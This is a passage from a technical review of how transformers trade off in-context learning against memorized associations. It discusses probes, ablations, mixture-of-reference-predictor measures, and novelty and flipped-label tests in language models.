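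A network retrained with those three heads switched off from the start still developed ICL, only slightly later, and lost it somewhat more slowly. Other heads must have taken over. Removing a head from a trained network can show that the network uses it, but not that ICL needs that head to develop.

These experiments also help explain the final new-label score of about 0.5. In the earlier additive example, the network kept a working context circuit, but memory overrode it. The 2025 network instead lost the ability to match, because its first layer no longer supplied the images as keys. It kept the second half of the circuit, so a network can score at chance and still have part of its ICL circuit.

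### Stored knowledge that the no-match probe misses

The clearest case of a probe failing to detect something the network has stored involves the direct route from the query image to the output. With every attention head removed, the network still ranked the right label above the wrong one on 62.46% of label-present sequences, but the no-match probe scored near zero and so barely detected this weak memory.

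If the right label ranks above a randomly chosen one 62.46% of the time, then on average about 37.5% of the other labels, or about 4,800 of the 12,800, rank above it. The no-match probe counts an answer as correct only if the right label ranks above all the others, so an association this weak almost always scores zero.

This knowledge contributes little to the network's answers. When Singh and colleagues removed the direct route and kept the attention heads' contributions intact, label-present accuracy fell only from 98.74% to 96.72%. The error rate more than doubled, however, so the direct route probably helps on some difficult sequences. The near-zero no-match score is still a fair guide to the network's dominant strategy.

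### How CIWL can help ICL and later prevent it

The shared second layer suggests that learning one strategy could help the network learn the other. Singh and colleagues tested this with training data that only ICL can solve, in which the labels change from sequence to sequence. The two-layer network made little progress from scratch, but it learned ICL quickly when the researchers copied in the second layer and output weights from the end of the original run and held them fixed.

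That second layer had been part of an ICL circuit earlier in training, which might explain why it helped. The researchers therefore repeated the test with weights from a network trained only on label-present sequences. This network had learned CIWL, and ICL had never been useful to it. Its second layer made ICL learnable if they took it after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences, but not earlier or later. They suggest that the late weights had become too specialized for CIWL.

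Part of the benefit may come from having learned to copy labels, which both strategies require. Singh and colleagues found in 2024 that copying takes longer to learn when there are more labels, and here there were 12,800.

The original network and the one trained only on label-present sequences both ended up using CIWL, so they would presumably score similarly on the probes. But only the original network's second layer could still support ICL. The probes measure what a network does now, so they can't be used to detect this difference in what each network could easily learn.

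CIWL can also keep ICL from developing. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from the run on label-present sequences and continued training them on ordinary bursty data. ICL appeared and then faded, as it usually does on such data, when training continued from early checkpoints, but it never appeared when training continued from later ones, at which CIWL had fully formed.

The experiment shows that ICL fails to emerge in networks that had not used it before, but it doesn't test whether ICL can return after being lost. A network that has lost ICL probably faces the same obstacle, because CIWL already gets nearly every training sequence right and leaves little error for ICL to correct. However, ICL did return in the run with MLP layers and five drawings per class, so this obstacle doesn't always prevent it.

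CIWL affects ICL more than ICL affects CIWL. When Singh and colleagues stopped the first-layer heads from attending to the previous image throughout training, ICL never appeared, but CIWL developed much as before. The network can therefore develop CIWL without first developing ICL, and ICL doesn't seem to slow CIWL down much.

### Penalizing one part of a larger network

The 12-layer networks of 2023 had MLP layers and an image encoder that learned during training, so their memory could be in more places. Singh and colleagues looked for it by applying weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to one part of the network at a time.

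When they applied it only to the attention layers, ICL still faded, but ICL persisted much better when they targeted only the MLP layers or only the image encoder. Since MLP layers have been linked to stored facts, the researchers concluded that ICL normally fades because it competes with in-weights circuits, and that weakening those circuits helps ICL persist.

This fits their finding that networks with wider internal vectors reached higher ICL scores and lost ICL more slowly. Extra width did not consistently help networks trained on data that only ICL could solve, so it probably helped in the mixed case by giving the two strategies more room.

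Weight decay is less precise than ablation because it changes the whole course of training. Penalizing the encoder, for instance, might make individual characters harder to memorize or change how easily the network can match them. Still, the experiment suggests that much of what displaced ICL in the larger networks depended on parts that were missing from the two-layer network or were not trained in it.

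### Independent circuits or shared ones

In Nguyen and Reddy's additive model, the matching and memorizing circuits share no parts. They compete only because when one reduces the error, less error remains for the other to learn from.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* gives a precise version of this effect for a two-layer network without MLPs. Its matching circuit has three parts, and its memory is a single direct route from the input token to the output. Ablations confirmed that the three parts alone produce ICL and the direct route alone produces IWL. Once the direct route has memorized the common pairs, the training signal for the matching circuit shrinks by a factor of about

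r + (1 − r)v,

where r is the share of queries that are rare tokens and v is the share of common queries whose partner in the context differs from the usual one. If both are 10%, the matching circuit gets 19% of its normal signal. If both are zero, it gets almost none. All-bursty training with fixed labels resembles this last case, because the labels in the context always agree with memory.

Circuits that share no parts can therefore explain why ICL fails to appear once another strategy has fully formed. They can't easily explain why a second layer trained only for CIWL makes ICL learnable. For that, Singh and colleagues propose "coopetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition, and describe it with a simplified loss:

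L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The vectors a and d represent the first layer's role in ICL and in CIWL, and b and c represent the second-layer parts that both strategies use. Starred vectors are the target values. The symbol ⊗ denotes the product of the vectors, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are right. The last term represents competition for the first layer by penalizing having a and d at the same time. When μ is positive, only CIWL can bring the loss to zero.

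In simulations, the researchers made d larger than a, so d took longer to learn. ICL developed first and then faded as d caught up, but it stayed when μ was set to zero. The researchers built both the sharing and the competition into the model, so it can't prove that either exists in a transformer, but it shows that together they are enough to produce transience. The model also led them to make matching easier by putting an exact copy of the query in the context, which they did in the run mentioned earlier where ICL persisted.

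The two accounts also differ on what makes ICL fade. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, ICL faded only when a penalty on large weights was stronger for the attention head than for the MLP. Their theory predicts that ICL will last without such a penalty. The 2023 networks lost ICL without any penalty, so the theory doesn't fully explain them, although it is consistent with the finding that penalizing the MLP layers protects ICL.

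Differences in experimental design may explain much of the disagreement. Nguyen and Reddy combined each item and its label in a single input vector, so matching required only one attention layer and no head had to link a label to the preceding item. They also gave the network an MLP that could memorize on its own. The 2025 network received images and labels separately and had no MLP, so both strategies had to run mainly through the same attention heads. An ordinary transformer has MLPs and several attention layers, and could well contain both shared and separate circuits.

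How to read a probe score depends on whether the circuits are independent or share a first layer. If they are independent, the new-label score on unfamiliar classes mostly reflects the context circuit, and a falling swapped-label score may only mean that memory has grown stronger. Removing the memory circuit should then bring back the context's answer. If the circuits share a first layer, a single change can both lower the new-label score and raise the label-present score, so the two shifts aren't separate evidence that one circuit has decayed and another has grown. A swapped-label score of 0.5 could also come from a first layer partway between two roles, with no complete ICL circuit left to uncover.

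### How far the two-layer results extend

Even in two-layer networks, the layer that changes isn't always the first. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained networks with MLPs on sequences from Markov chains, which move between ten states with fixed probabilities. A network could estimate those probabilities from the sequence, which also works for chains it wasn't trained on. Or it could use the sequence to identify which training chain produced it, then use the probabilities stored in its weights.

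The researchers traced the circuits by cutting one connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the most accurate version of each strategy, the first layer attended to the previous state. The second layer searched for matching states when the network estimated the probabilities, but averaged over the whole sequence when the network recognized a chain. When the network trained on between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, the estimating strategy appeared first and later gave way to recognition, so a similar transition occurred here mainly in the second layer and the MLPs.

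Gibson and colleagues also found direct evidence of a race between the strategies. When they slowed down learning in the matching circuit, the network needed about twice as many training chains to learn to estimate. When they sped up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity, it needed about ten times as many. Circuits can evidently share a first layer and still compete in the way Nguyen and Reddy describe.

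Large language models divide the work among many more heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters that classified sentences using invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". About 20 heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the position of its label. About 90 heads in later layers match that class to the query's and copy the label. This is recognizably the same match-and-copy procedure, but no single head contributes much to the answer.

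When the labels were real words that described the classes, the circuit carried the part of the models' preference that followed the examples but not the part that followed the words' meanings. This result looks more like separate circuits than the shared heads of the 2025 network, which handle both stored associations and context labels.

Gao and Gao also found that these models barely use the copying heads unless some label appears more than once in the prompt. A new-label probe with only one example per class, like the one for the 2025 network, might therefore give a language model a low score even if it has a working circuit.

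Kapl and colleagues also ran ablations in language models. Removing the heads that behaved most like induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in grown and looped models than in ordinary ones. This is consistent with the higher new-label scores of grown and looped models on Omniglot, but the ablations and probes were run on different networks.

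## Graded measures that compare a network with reference strategies

The probes that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, and most later ones, count right answers. This count uses only the network's most probable label and ignores the rest of its output probabilities. Some researchers use the full set of probabilities too, by measuring how close they are to what two reference predictors, an ideal memorizer and an ideal context-user, would each predict on a given sequence.

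### Two networks with the same score

A small hypothetical example shows what the extra information is worth. On the swapped-label probe, suppose an ideal context-user gives the context's label a probability of 0.95 and an ideal memorizer gives it 0.05. A network averages the two, with weight w on the memorizer, so it gives the context's label a probability of

p = 0.05w + 0.95(1 − w)

| Weight on memory, w | Probability of the context's label | Swapped-label score |
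|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.905 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 0 |

The networks with weights of 0.60 and 0.95 both score 0, although the first draws 40% of its prediction from the context and the second 5%. The networks with weights of 0.40 and 0.60 are much more alike but get opposite scores. Solving the equation for w gives w = (0.95 − p) / 0.9, which recovers the mixture in every row.

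### Reference predictors for noisy items

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, applied this idea to three tasks, including a classification task adapted from Nguyen and Reddy's. Its training set has D items, each a vector of 8 or 16 random numbers with a fixed label, 0 or 1. D ranges from 4 to 4,096. A sequence holds between 128 and 384 items, and the query is always another copy of an item in the context. Each copy carries fresh noise with half the variance of the item, so the query never matches anything exactly.

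Both reference predictors weigh a list of candidates by how well each would explain the query, then add up the weights of the candidates whose label is 1:

P(label 1) = Σ e^(−c·d²) over candidates with label 1 / Σ e^(−c·d²) over all candidates

Here d is the distance from the query to the candidate, after a small rescaling to allow for noise. The memorizing predictor's candidates are the D clean training items, and it does not use the context. The generalizing predictor's candidates are the noisy items in the context, and it does not use the training set. The constant c sets how quickly a candidate's weight falls with distance. For items of m numbers, c is 1.5m for the memorizing predictor and 0.9m for the generalizing one, which must allow for larger mismatches because it compares two noisy copies.

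The noise lets the method work on ordinary sequences. Without it, both predictors would give the right label with near certainty, and their outputs would be nearly indistinguishable. The noise makes them differ in confidence and sometimes mistake the query for different items, so researchers can compare a network with them without contradicting its training labels.

To place a network h between the generalizing predictor G and the memorizing predictor M, Wurgaft and colleagues used a relative distance:

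relative distance = ½ · [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)]

In this formula, d is the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The result is 0 for a network identical to G and 1 for a network identical to M. The two networks that scored 0 in the example above would get 0.58 and 0.92.

The formula assumes that the network lies on a line between the two references. A network that is equally far from both gets 0.5, whether it is an even blend of them or resembles neither. If the assumption fails badly, the value can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and the researchers then set it to the nearer end. They also plotted the absolute distances, which show whether a network resembles either reference. The measure is weakest where G and M make nearly the same predictions, because it divides by the difference between those predictions.

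### Predicting the mixture

Wurgaft and colleagues then tried to predict the mixture from two facts about the training run, the number of steps N and the number of items D. They modelled the network's output as

prediction = w · M + (1 − w) · G, with w = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

This is a posterior-weighted average. In Bayesian terms, w is the probability that a learner would assign to the memorizing predictor after seeing the training data, and η is the logarithm of the odds in its favour:

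η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) · log 2

The first term is the evidence. ΔL is how much lower M's average loss on training sequences is than G's. The evidence grows with N, but more slowly than N because networks make imperfect use of their data. The second term is a penalty for complexity. K_M and K_G are the sizes of the two predictors as compressed computer files, including any data they need. M must include a table of all D items, so its penalty grows with D. The penalty dominates early in training and favours G, but the evidence may later outweigh it and favour M, which is how the theory explains transience.

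The researchers fitted only α, β and γ, choosing the values that brought the mixture's predictions closest to the network's outputs. They used the same three values for the checkpoints of 11 training runs with different D, instead of fitting w separately at each point in training. They fitted the values on 80% of the combinations of N and D and kept the other 20% for testing.

For the classification task, the mixture's mean agreement with the network's predictions was 0.92. The correlation between w and the relative distance was 0.98, although the fitting had not used the relative distance. The mixture had only three free parameters and was fitted without access to the network's weights. The fit got worse when the researchers removed any of the three parameters.

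The theory breaks down in places. Taken literally, it implies that an untrained network generalizes perfectly, because at N = 0 only the complexity penalty counts. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore applied it only after the network had come reasonably close to some blend of G and M. The theory also failed in three conditions with 16-number items and small D. The networks there behaved like memorizers, but the two compressed files were about the same size, so the formula gave memorization no advantage. The researchers multiplied the file size of G's code by five in those conditions, which removed most of the mismatch. Because they made this adjustment after seeing the problem, it suggests that file size is a rough guide to what a transformer finds simple.

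Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a separate IWL evaluation modelled on the no-match probe, with no copy of the query's item in the context. They plotted performance at the end of training against D, with both reference predictors on the same axes. The predictors are a useful addition to an ordinary probe because even an ideal memorizer misidentifies some noisy queries, so its score is a fairer ceiling for a network than 100%. They fitted the mixture to ordinary sequences, so the two measurements are partly independent. They leave open whether the fitted mixture would also predict behaviour on sequences unlike those in training, which most probes use.

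### Three scores for fine-tuned language models

*Contrast Matters* compares a model's output with its own output in another context, or with the answers shown in the prompt, because nobody can specify the ideal memorizer for English-to-Tamil translation. The researchers fine-tuned four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation, database queries and semantic parsing, with up to five worked examples in each training prompt. They chose these examples at random, by similarity to the input, or by a "contrastive" method that mixes random contexts, similar contexts and contexts in which one related example appears among random ones.

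Let ŷ be the model's output for an input x, and let the prompt contain inputs x_j with answers y_j. The function sim measures the similarity of two answers and κ the similarity of two inputs. Each score is an average over many test inputs:

IWL-score = sim(ŷ with random examples, ŷ with no examples)

ICL-score = Σ κ(x, x_j) · sim(ŷ, y_j) / Σ κ(x, x_j)

Copy-score = the largest sim(ŷ, y_j) among the examples other than the paraphrase

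For the ICL-score, the prompt contains a paraphrase of x with the correct answer, among random examples. The copy-score uses the same prompt but with the answers shuffled so that none stays with its original input. A model that matches inputs should then give the answer now paired with the paraphrase, which the copy-score does not count. A model that copies without regard to the inputs may give one of the other answers in the prompt.

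The ICL-score dropped steadily when the training examples were random. Models trained this way barely improved when the prompt included a closely related example, and on those prompts they did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples. Training on similar examples gave the lowest IWL-scores and the highest copy-scores. The contrastive recipe kept both the IWL-score and the ICL-score high without much copying.

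In one case of blind copying, a model trained on similar examples was asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report. It returned the Tamil translation of a sentence about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison, copied word for word from the prompt. The only obvious link between the two sentences was the word "Iraq".

These scores need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of a mixture. Each can also be high for more than one reason. The IWL-score measures how little irrelevant examples change the model's output, so a model that gives the same bad translation with and without them gets the maximum score. A model with excellent ICL would also ignore irrelevant examples. The ICL-score uses a paraphrase that comes with the correct answer, so a model that translates well from memory also scores highly. Even perfect use of the paraphrase does not give an ICL-score of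 1. If κ is 0.9 for the paraphrase and 0.1 for each of two other examples, and the correct answer has a similarity of 0.2 to each of their answers, a model that outputs the correct answer scores 0.94 / 1.1, or about 0.85.

The copy-score has the same problem as the ICL-score. The shuffled prompt still contains the correct answer, paired with the wrong input, so a model that translates correctly without using the prompt will produce output that resembles that answer. The researchers reduced this overlap by using BLEU, which counts shared strings of words, so a correct translation in the model's own wording scores lower than a verbatim copy. The results also suggest that recall doesn't dominate this score, since the copy-score fell with random examples while the IWL-score rose. The researchers treat the copy-score as a stress test because a shuffled prompt never occurs in training or normal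 use.

### Strategies missing from the list

A fit can only divide a network among the strategies that someone thought to include. Suppose researchers have references for pure ICL and pure IWL, but the network in fact uses CIWL. For a query X whose stored label is 23, they record the probability of 23:

| Sequence | ICL reference | IWL reference | CIWL network | Fitted weight on IWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
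| Swapped-label: X 24, Y 23, X ? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No-match: A 7, B 310, X ? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 or 0 | 0.5 |

The network looks like a pure memorizer, with a perfect fit, when tested only on swapped-label sequences, and like a pure context-user when tested only on no-match sequences. A least-squares fit to both kinds together gives an equal mix of these two strategies, though the network uses neither.

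The remedy is to give CIWL its own reference. Singh and colleagues defined it by its probe scores, so researchers would have to turn it into a formula first. With s(q, y) again standing for the strength of an association in the weights, one candidate is

P(y) = e^(s(q, y)) / Σ e^(s(q, y′)), summing over the labels y′ in the context,

with a probability of 0 for every other label. The test sequences also have to separate the references. With only swapped-label sequences, a fit could divide the weight between IWL and CIWL in any proportion. Adding no-match sequences would settle it.

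Omitting CIWL does little harm in the classification task of Wurgaft and colleagues. The task has only two labels, and both are almost always in the context, so CIWL and IWL make the same prediction. But a different hybrid is possible because the query is always a copy of something in the context. A network could use the context to work out which training items are present, then compare the query only with the clean, stored versions of those items. With 512 training items and a sequence of 128, that would rule out at least three-quarters of the candidates. This rule would beat both references on training sequences, and a fit with only M and G could not identify it.

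Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, used four references. Their transformers learned to continue sequences from Markov chains, and each reference either drew on the training chains or relied on the context alone, using counts of single states or of neighbouring pairs. At every checkpoint they chose the weights that minimized

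the average of (p_network − Σ w_a · p_a)², with every w_a ≥ 0 and Σ w_a = 1,

where p_a is the prediction of reference a. They also checked what happens with bad references. When they used four arbitrary predictors, such as one that always names the same state, the method still returned weights, but these hardly changed during training. When they offered all eight predictors together, the arbitrary ones got almost no weight. This is good evidence that the method can reject irrelevant strategies. It doesn't show that it would notice a missing one.

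Reference strategies can also be too similar to distinguish. Gibson and colleagues measured the KL divergence between their networks and the same four kinds of predictor, giving equal weight to training chains and new ones. With many training chains, some networks early in training appeared close to both a memorizing and a generalizing predictor, because both predictors were themselves fairly close to assigning every state the same probability.

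Even an exact match with a reference strategy identifies only the network's prediction rule, not the circuit that implements it. Gibson and colleagues trained a small network that could not form an induction head on very diverse chains. Its predictions still approached those of the best generalizing reference, because it averaged information about neighbouring pairs into a summary vector and decoded that vector. Distance from the reference alone would not distinguish this network from one with an induction head.

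### What a poor fit can reveal

The size of the error left after fitting and where it occurs are therefore as important as the weights. In the CIWL example, the even blend predicts a probability of 0.5 for label 23 on every sequence, while the network gives 1 on swapped-label sequences and 0 on no-match ones. An error that depends this clearly on the type of sequence suggests that the blend is missing a strategy.

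A large error can also mean that the mixture differs between items. The earlier network with a weight of 0.60 on memory gave the context's label a probability of 0.41 on every swapped-label sequence. A divided network, which follows memory for 60% of the classes and the context for the rest, has the same average and gets the same fitted weight, but its individual predictions differ from 0.41 by 0.36 or 0.54. The theory of Wurgaft and colleagues cannot represent a divided network, because the theory's w is the same for every sequence at a given time in a training run. The gated model of Bryan Chan and colleagues can, because its weight depends on the input.

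Some networks may add the evidence from two circuits rather than average their predictions. In Nguyen and Reddy's additive model, two circuits that each give the right label a probability of about 95% on their own can give it 99.8% together, while a weighted average would stay at about 95%. A network that is consistently more confident than both references on training sequences is therefore more likely to be adding evidence than averaging predictions, provided the references have realistic levels of confidence.

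Park and colleagues found small errors, with a squared error of around 0.001 in most conditions. The error rose to about 0.005 near the boundaries where one strategy replaced another, so the networks departed slightly from a simple average there. The researchers also used weights fitted on training chains to predict performance on new chains. The predictions followed the general course of the networks' performance, but the networks always did slightly better than predicted. Park and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on memorized chains when a sequence resembles their training data. If so, weights measured on familiar sequences overstate how much a network depends on memory on new ones.

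## Novelty and conflict tests in language models

In the image-label experiments, researchers choose every association that the weights can store. A language model's weights hold many associations for each word, and nobody has a full list of them. Researchers can still run the same two kinds of test by giving the model either an item that its weights hold no information about or a context that contradicts what it learned about a familiar item.

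Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) applied novelty and conflict tests to the basic skill of telling nouns from adjectives in *Dual Process Learning*. A model can treat "dog" as a noun because of how its training text used the word or because of the word's position in the current sentence, and these two cues agree in most sentences.

### Switched words and random vectors

Anand and colleagues studied the MultiBERTs, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training, called checkpoints. These models learn to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles, without part-of-speech labels. To read out whether a model treated a word as a noun or an adjective, the researchers trained linear classifiers on its internal activations for nouns and adjectives in ordinary sentences, one for each layer and checkpoint. They took their main results from layer 7,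 where the classifiers performed best on ordinary text.

They then applied the classifiers to sentences of the form "The noun is adjective", in three versions:

| Version | Example | First content word, judged by position | First content word, judged by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The dog is happy | Noun | Noun |
| Switched | The happy is dog | Noun | Adjective |
| Random | The (random vector) is (random vector) | Noun | No information |

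The switched version creates a conflict, as the swapped-label probe does with images. The random version tests novelty. A language model first converts each word into an embedding, a stored vector that is adjusted during training. Anand and colleagues replaced the two embeddings with newly drawn random vectors, so the only clue to a word's class was its position.

They use this replacement to define two kinds of ICL. A model has structural ICL if it can still do a task presented in context when random vectors replace one or more of the embeddings. It has conditional ICL if it can do the task with the trained embeddings unchanged. Only the switched sentences test whether the model uses the context for real words, because it can solve the ordinary sentences from memory.

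In layer 7, accuracy on random vectors rose early in training and then fell to chance. Other middle layers did the same, while the earliest and latest layers stayed near chance throughout. For real words, the use of context faded much more slowly. On switched sentences, the classifiers increasingly labeled words by their usual class instead of their position. Layer 7's advantage over the embeddings alone, which contain no context, shrank to almost nothing, and did so faster for common words than for rare ones.

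That second comparison is weak evidence that the models stopped using context. If the embeddings alone allow 97% accuracy, layer 7 can add at most three points, however well it uses the sentence. The switched sentences are better evidence, but the result depends on which cue the classifier used. It learned from ordinary text, where a word's identity and its position nearly always indicate the same part of speech, so it could rely on either. As the embeddings came to encode parts of speech more clearly, the classifier may have relied more on word identity. Layer 7 could still have contained information about position that didn't affect the result.

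### A task without a classifier

Anand and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by training a small six-layer transformer to produce the answers itself. The artificial language had 10,000 words. Each sequence contained a short sentence of the form "dog is happy" or "is happy dog", followed by one of its two content words as the query. The correct response was the adjective followed by the noun twice if the query was the noun, and the adjective three times if the query was the adjective. For "dog is happy" and the query "dog", the correct response was "happy dog dog".

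One word in ten could be either a noun or an adjective. The sentence always showed which, so ICL could classify every query correctly, whereas memory alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. ICL needed this small advantage and never emerged when every word had a fixed class. The tests used only words with a fixed class, on which both strategies could succeed.

Structural ICL again peaked early, and accuracy on random vectors then fell to zero for every word distribution tested. Conditional ICL usually persisted. On switched sentences, most networks still used the context at least some of the time, especially for rare words. The exception was the network trained on a highly skewed Zipf distribution (exponent 1.5), in which some words hardly ever appeared. It lost both kinds of ICL and failed on the rare words.

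In another condition, half of all the words were ambiguous. The network relied on context even for the unambiguous words, but it still lost structural ICL. A network can therefore depend on context for all its trained words and fail completely on random vectors.

Anand and colleagues found the same split in a version of the image-label task that used 1,600 learned embeddings instead of drawings. With new labels, the network could still match trained items but abruptly lost the ability to match random vectors. In 2022, Chan and colleagues found nearly equal scores on trained and held-out characters. The image encoder may explain the difference. It processes a held-out drawing the same way as a familiar one, so the resulting vector probably resembles those from training, but a new random vector need not resemble a learned embedding.

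Nguyen and Reddy's test on random vectors didn't have this problem, because their training items were also fixed random vectors. In Anand and colleagues' experiments, the trained embeddings changed but the distribution of the test vectors did not.

### A lost strategy or an unfamiliar input?

A network may fail on random vectors because it no longer works out a word's class from the sentence, or because the vectors no longer resemble the inputs it receives. Anand and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in the embeddings from their artificial language. After ordinary training, the embeddings formed separate clusters of nouns and adjectives, far from the random vectors. Structural ICL disappeared when these clusters began to form.

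Resetting all the embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps, a method called active forgetting, prevented the loss of structural ICL. The network then reached nearly perfect accuracy on new random vectors, but it could no longer store information about individual words. Resetting the embeddings only during an early part of training preserved structural ICL and still allowed the network to memorize common words later. A stronger penalty on large weights had little or no effect. The resets alone don't settle the question, because they both make random vectors familiar and make memorized embeddings useless.

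An experiment with GPT-2 large, an older language model, is more informative. The model had to complete syllogisms of this form:

All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …

The score is the probability of the correct answer, Z, relative to Y, so chance is 50%. With a random vector as X, GPT-2 scored 2%. Anand and colleagues then trained it for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia text, with random vectors in place of about a tenth of the tokens, and restored the original embeddings after each step. The score rose to 92.7%, while the score on ordinary syllogisms barely changed. The same amount of ordinary training left the score on random vectors well below chance. Because the extra training used Wikipedia text and not syllogisms, GPT-2 probably already had most of the mechanisms it needed and only had to adapt to unfamiliar inputs.

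The initial score of 2% shows a consistent preference for Y. In the prompt, Y comes directly after the first "X are" and appears twice, so the model may have been copying from the context by a simpler rule. Pythia-1.4B, another language model, also ended training below chance on this test, after an early peak. These low scores show that the models failed at the syllogism, but the models may still have used the context.

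In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on logic puzzles such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" and kept 100 symbols out of the training data. The networks had to write out their reasoning, so they had to produce the symbols as well as read them. A standard transformer failed when even one symbol was new, because it had learned never to output symbols missing from its training data.

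The vectors of the unused symbols had also become nearly identical. These networks, like many language models, use the same vector to read a symbol and to produce it. Training lowers the probability of all the unused symbols in much the same way, and a penalty on large weights shrinks the remaining differences between their vectors. Lazić and colleagues proved that one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between two such output vectors by at most

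1 − ηλ + ηr²p

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the penalty, r is the maximum length of the network's final representation, and p is the highest probability that the network assigns to either symbol on any training example. As the network learns not to output the symbols, p approaches zero. Once r²p is smaller than λ, the distance shrinks at every step.

The same thing seems to happen in full-sized models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that their developers deliberately left unused. In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of these tokens is 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. A value of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. In the larger models, the average for unused tokens is between 0.23 and 0.33.

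This collapse can't explain all the failures that Anand and colleagues saw. Their tests of nouns and adjectives used new random vectors that hadn't gone through training. Their classifier didn't require the model to output the new word, and the answer to each syllogism was an ordinary letter. These failures more likely come from how the model processes the unfamiliar vector as input.

Lazić and colleagues also gave some networks a shortcut for copying symbols from the input to the output. Early in training, networks with 600, 2,400 and 9,600 training symbols could all handle one new symbol, but only those with 9,600 kept this ability. When they froze the embeddings at their initial random values, networks of every vocabulary size could handle new symbols. Freezing keeps new symbols as familiar as old ones, so this result also supports the explanation based on unfamiliar inputs.

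The two groups disagree about whether temporary resets are enough. Lazić and colleagues found that a standard transformer lost the ability to handle new symbols as soon as the resets stopped. A transformer with the copying shortcut kept the ability unless the training vocabulary was very small. Their task requires a network to tell many new symbols apart and write them out, which may be why temporary resets weren't enough.

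The evidence suggests that unfamiliar input explains much of the failure on random vectors. The networks still lose some generality, since early in training they can apply their rule to almost any vector, and later only to vectors that resemble trained words. Researchers could test the unfamiliar-input explanation directly with new vectors from the region that trained embeddings occupy, such as equal blends of noun and adjective embeddings. If accuracy recovered, the network would still have the strategy, and the failure on random vectors would be due only to the choice of vectors.

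### New words made of familiar pieces

Language models rarely receive a completely untrained vector, because they build most unfamiliar words from familiar pieces. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested invented words of this kind in *From Copying to Composition*. One prompt defines four endings, "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gives examples of three of the four possible combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to give the word for "big many wug".

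A model that applies the definitions answers "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the endings of the closest example answers "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so the weights can't supply either answer. The test separates two ways of using the context that most ICL tests would not distinguish.

Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't determine the preference, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied while a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model applied the definitions.

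Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B through training and measured how its answer changed when they blocked its attention to particular words. At first, the ending in the closest example had more influence than the word "many" in the question. This reversed between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training text, but accuracy didn't rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens. The model's use of context therefore improved over a much longer period than the early peak in structural ICL would suggest. The two findings are compatible because the invented words consist of trained tokens and no memorized answer competes with the context.

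### Flipped labels

Most conflict tests on large language models swap the meanings of familiar label words. The examples in the prompt might label positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* made this test well known in 2023. It scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% meant that a model mostly followed the flipped examples. When every example was flipped, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 but only to about chance for the GPT-3 models. The paper concluded that the ability to override a label's usual meaning emerges with scale.

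A model can score near chance on flipped labels even when the examples strongly affect it. Gao and Gao measured how strongly models with 3 to 4 billion parameters preferred the label that fitted the examples, using the difference in log-probability between the two labels. For one Qwen3 model, this margin was about 5.4 with the natural labels. By comparing each prompt with its flipped version, they attributed about 2.9 of this to the examples and 2.5 to the meaning of the words. Flipping the labels reverses the sign of the second part, which then almost cancels the effect of the examples and leaves a margin of only about 0.4.

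Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they can't learn flipped meanings from a few examples. The results support a weaker conclusion. With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label on about 52% of sentiment questions. With eight correctly labelled examples, it gave the true label on about 93%, so flipping the labels changed nearly half of its answers. The paper's main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this rate would be zero for any model because it only counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

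The number of examples also matters. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a language model needed many more examples to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared prompting and fine-tuning of Gemma-2 27B on a puzzle that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. The model did very badly with only examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on single examples worked much better, and fine-tuning on prompts that contained several examples worked especially well. Both kinds of fine-tuning improved further when the prompt stated that the answers were swapped.

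Fine-tuning can store the reversed meanings in the weights, after which the examples no longer contradict what the model has learned. The fine-tuned models' success is therefore not clear evidence of in-context learning. Researchers could test whether a fine-tuned model still uses the examples by giving it prompts with the original labels and checking whether its answers change back.

### When a model copies from the labels shown

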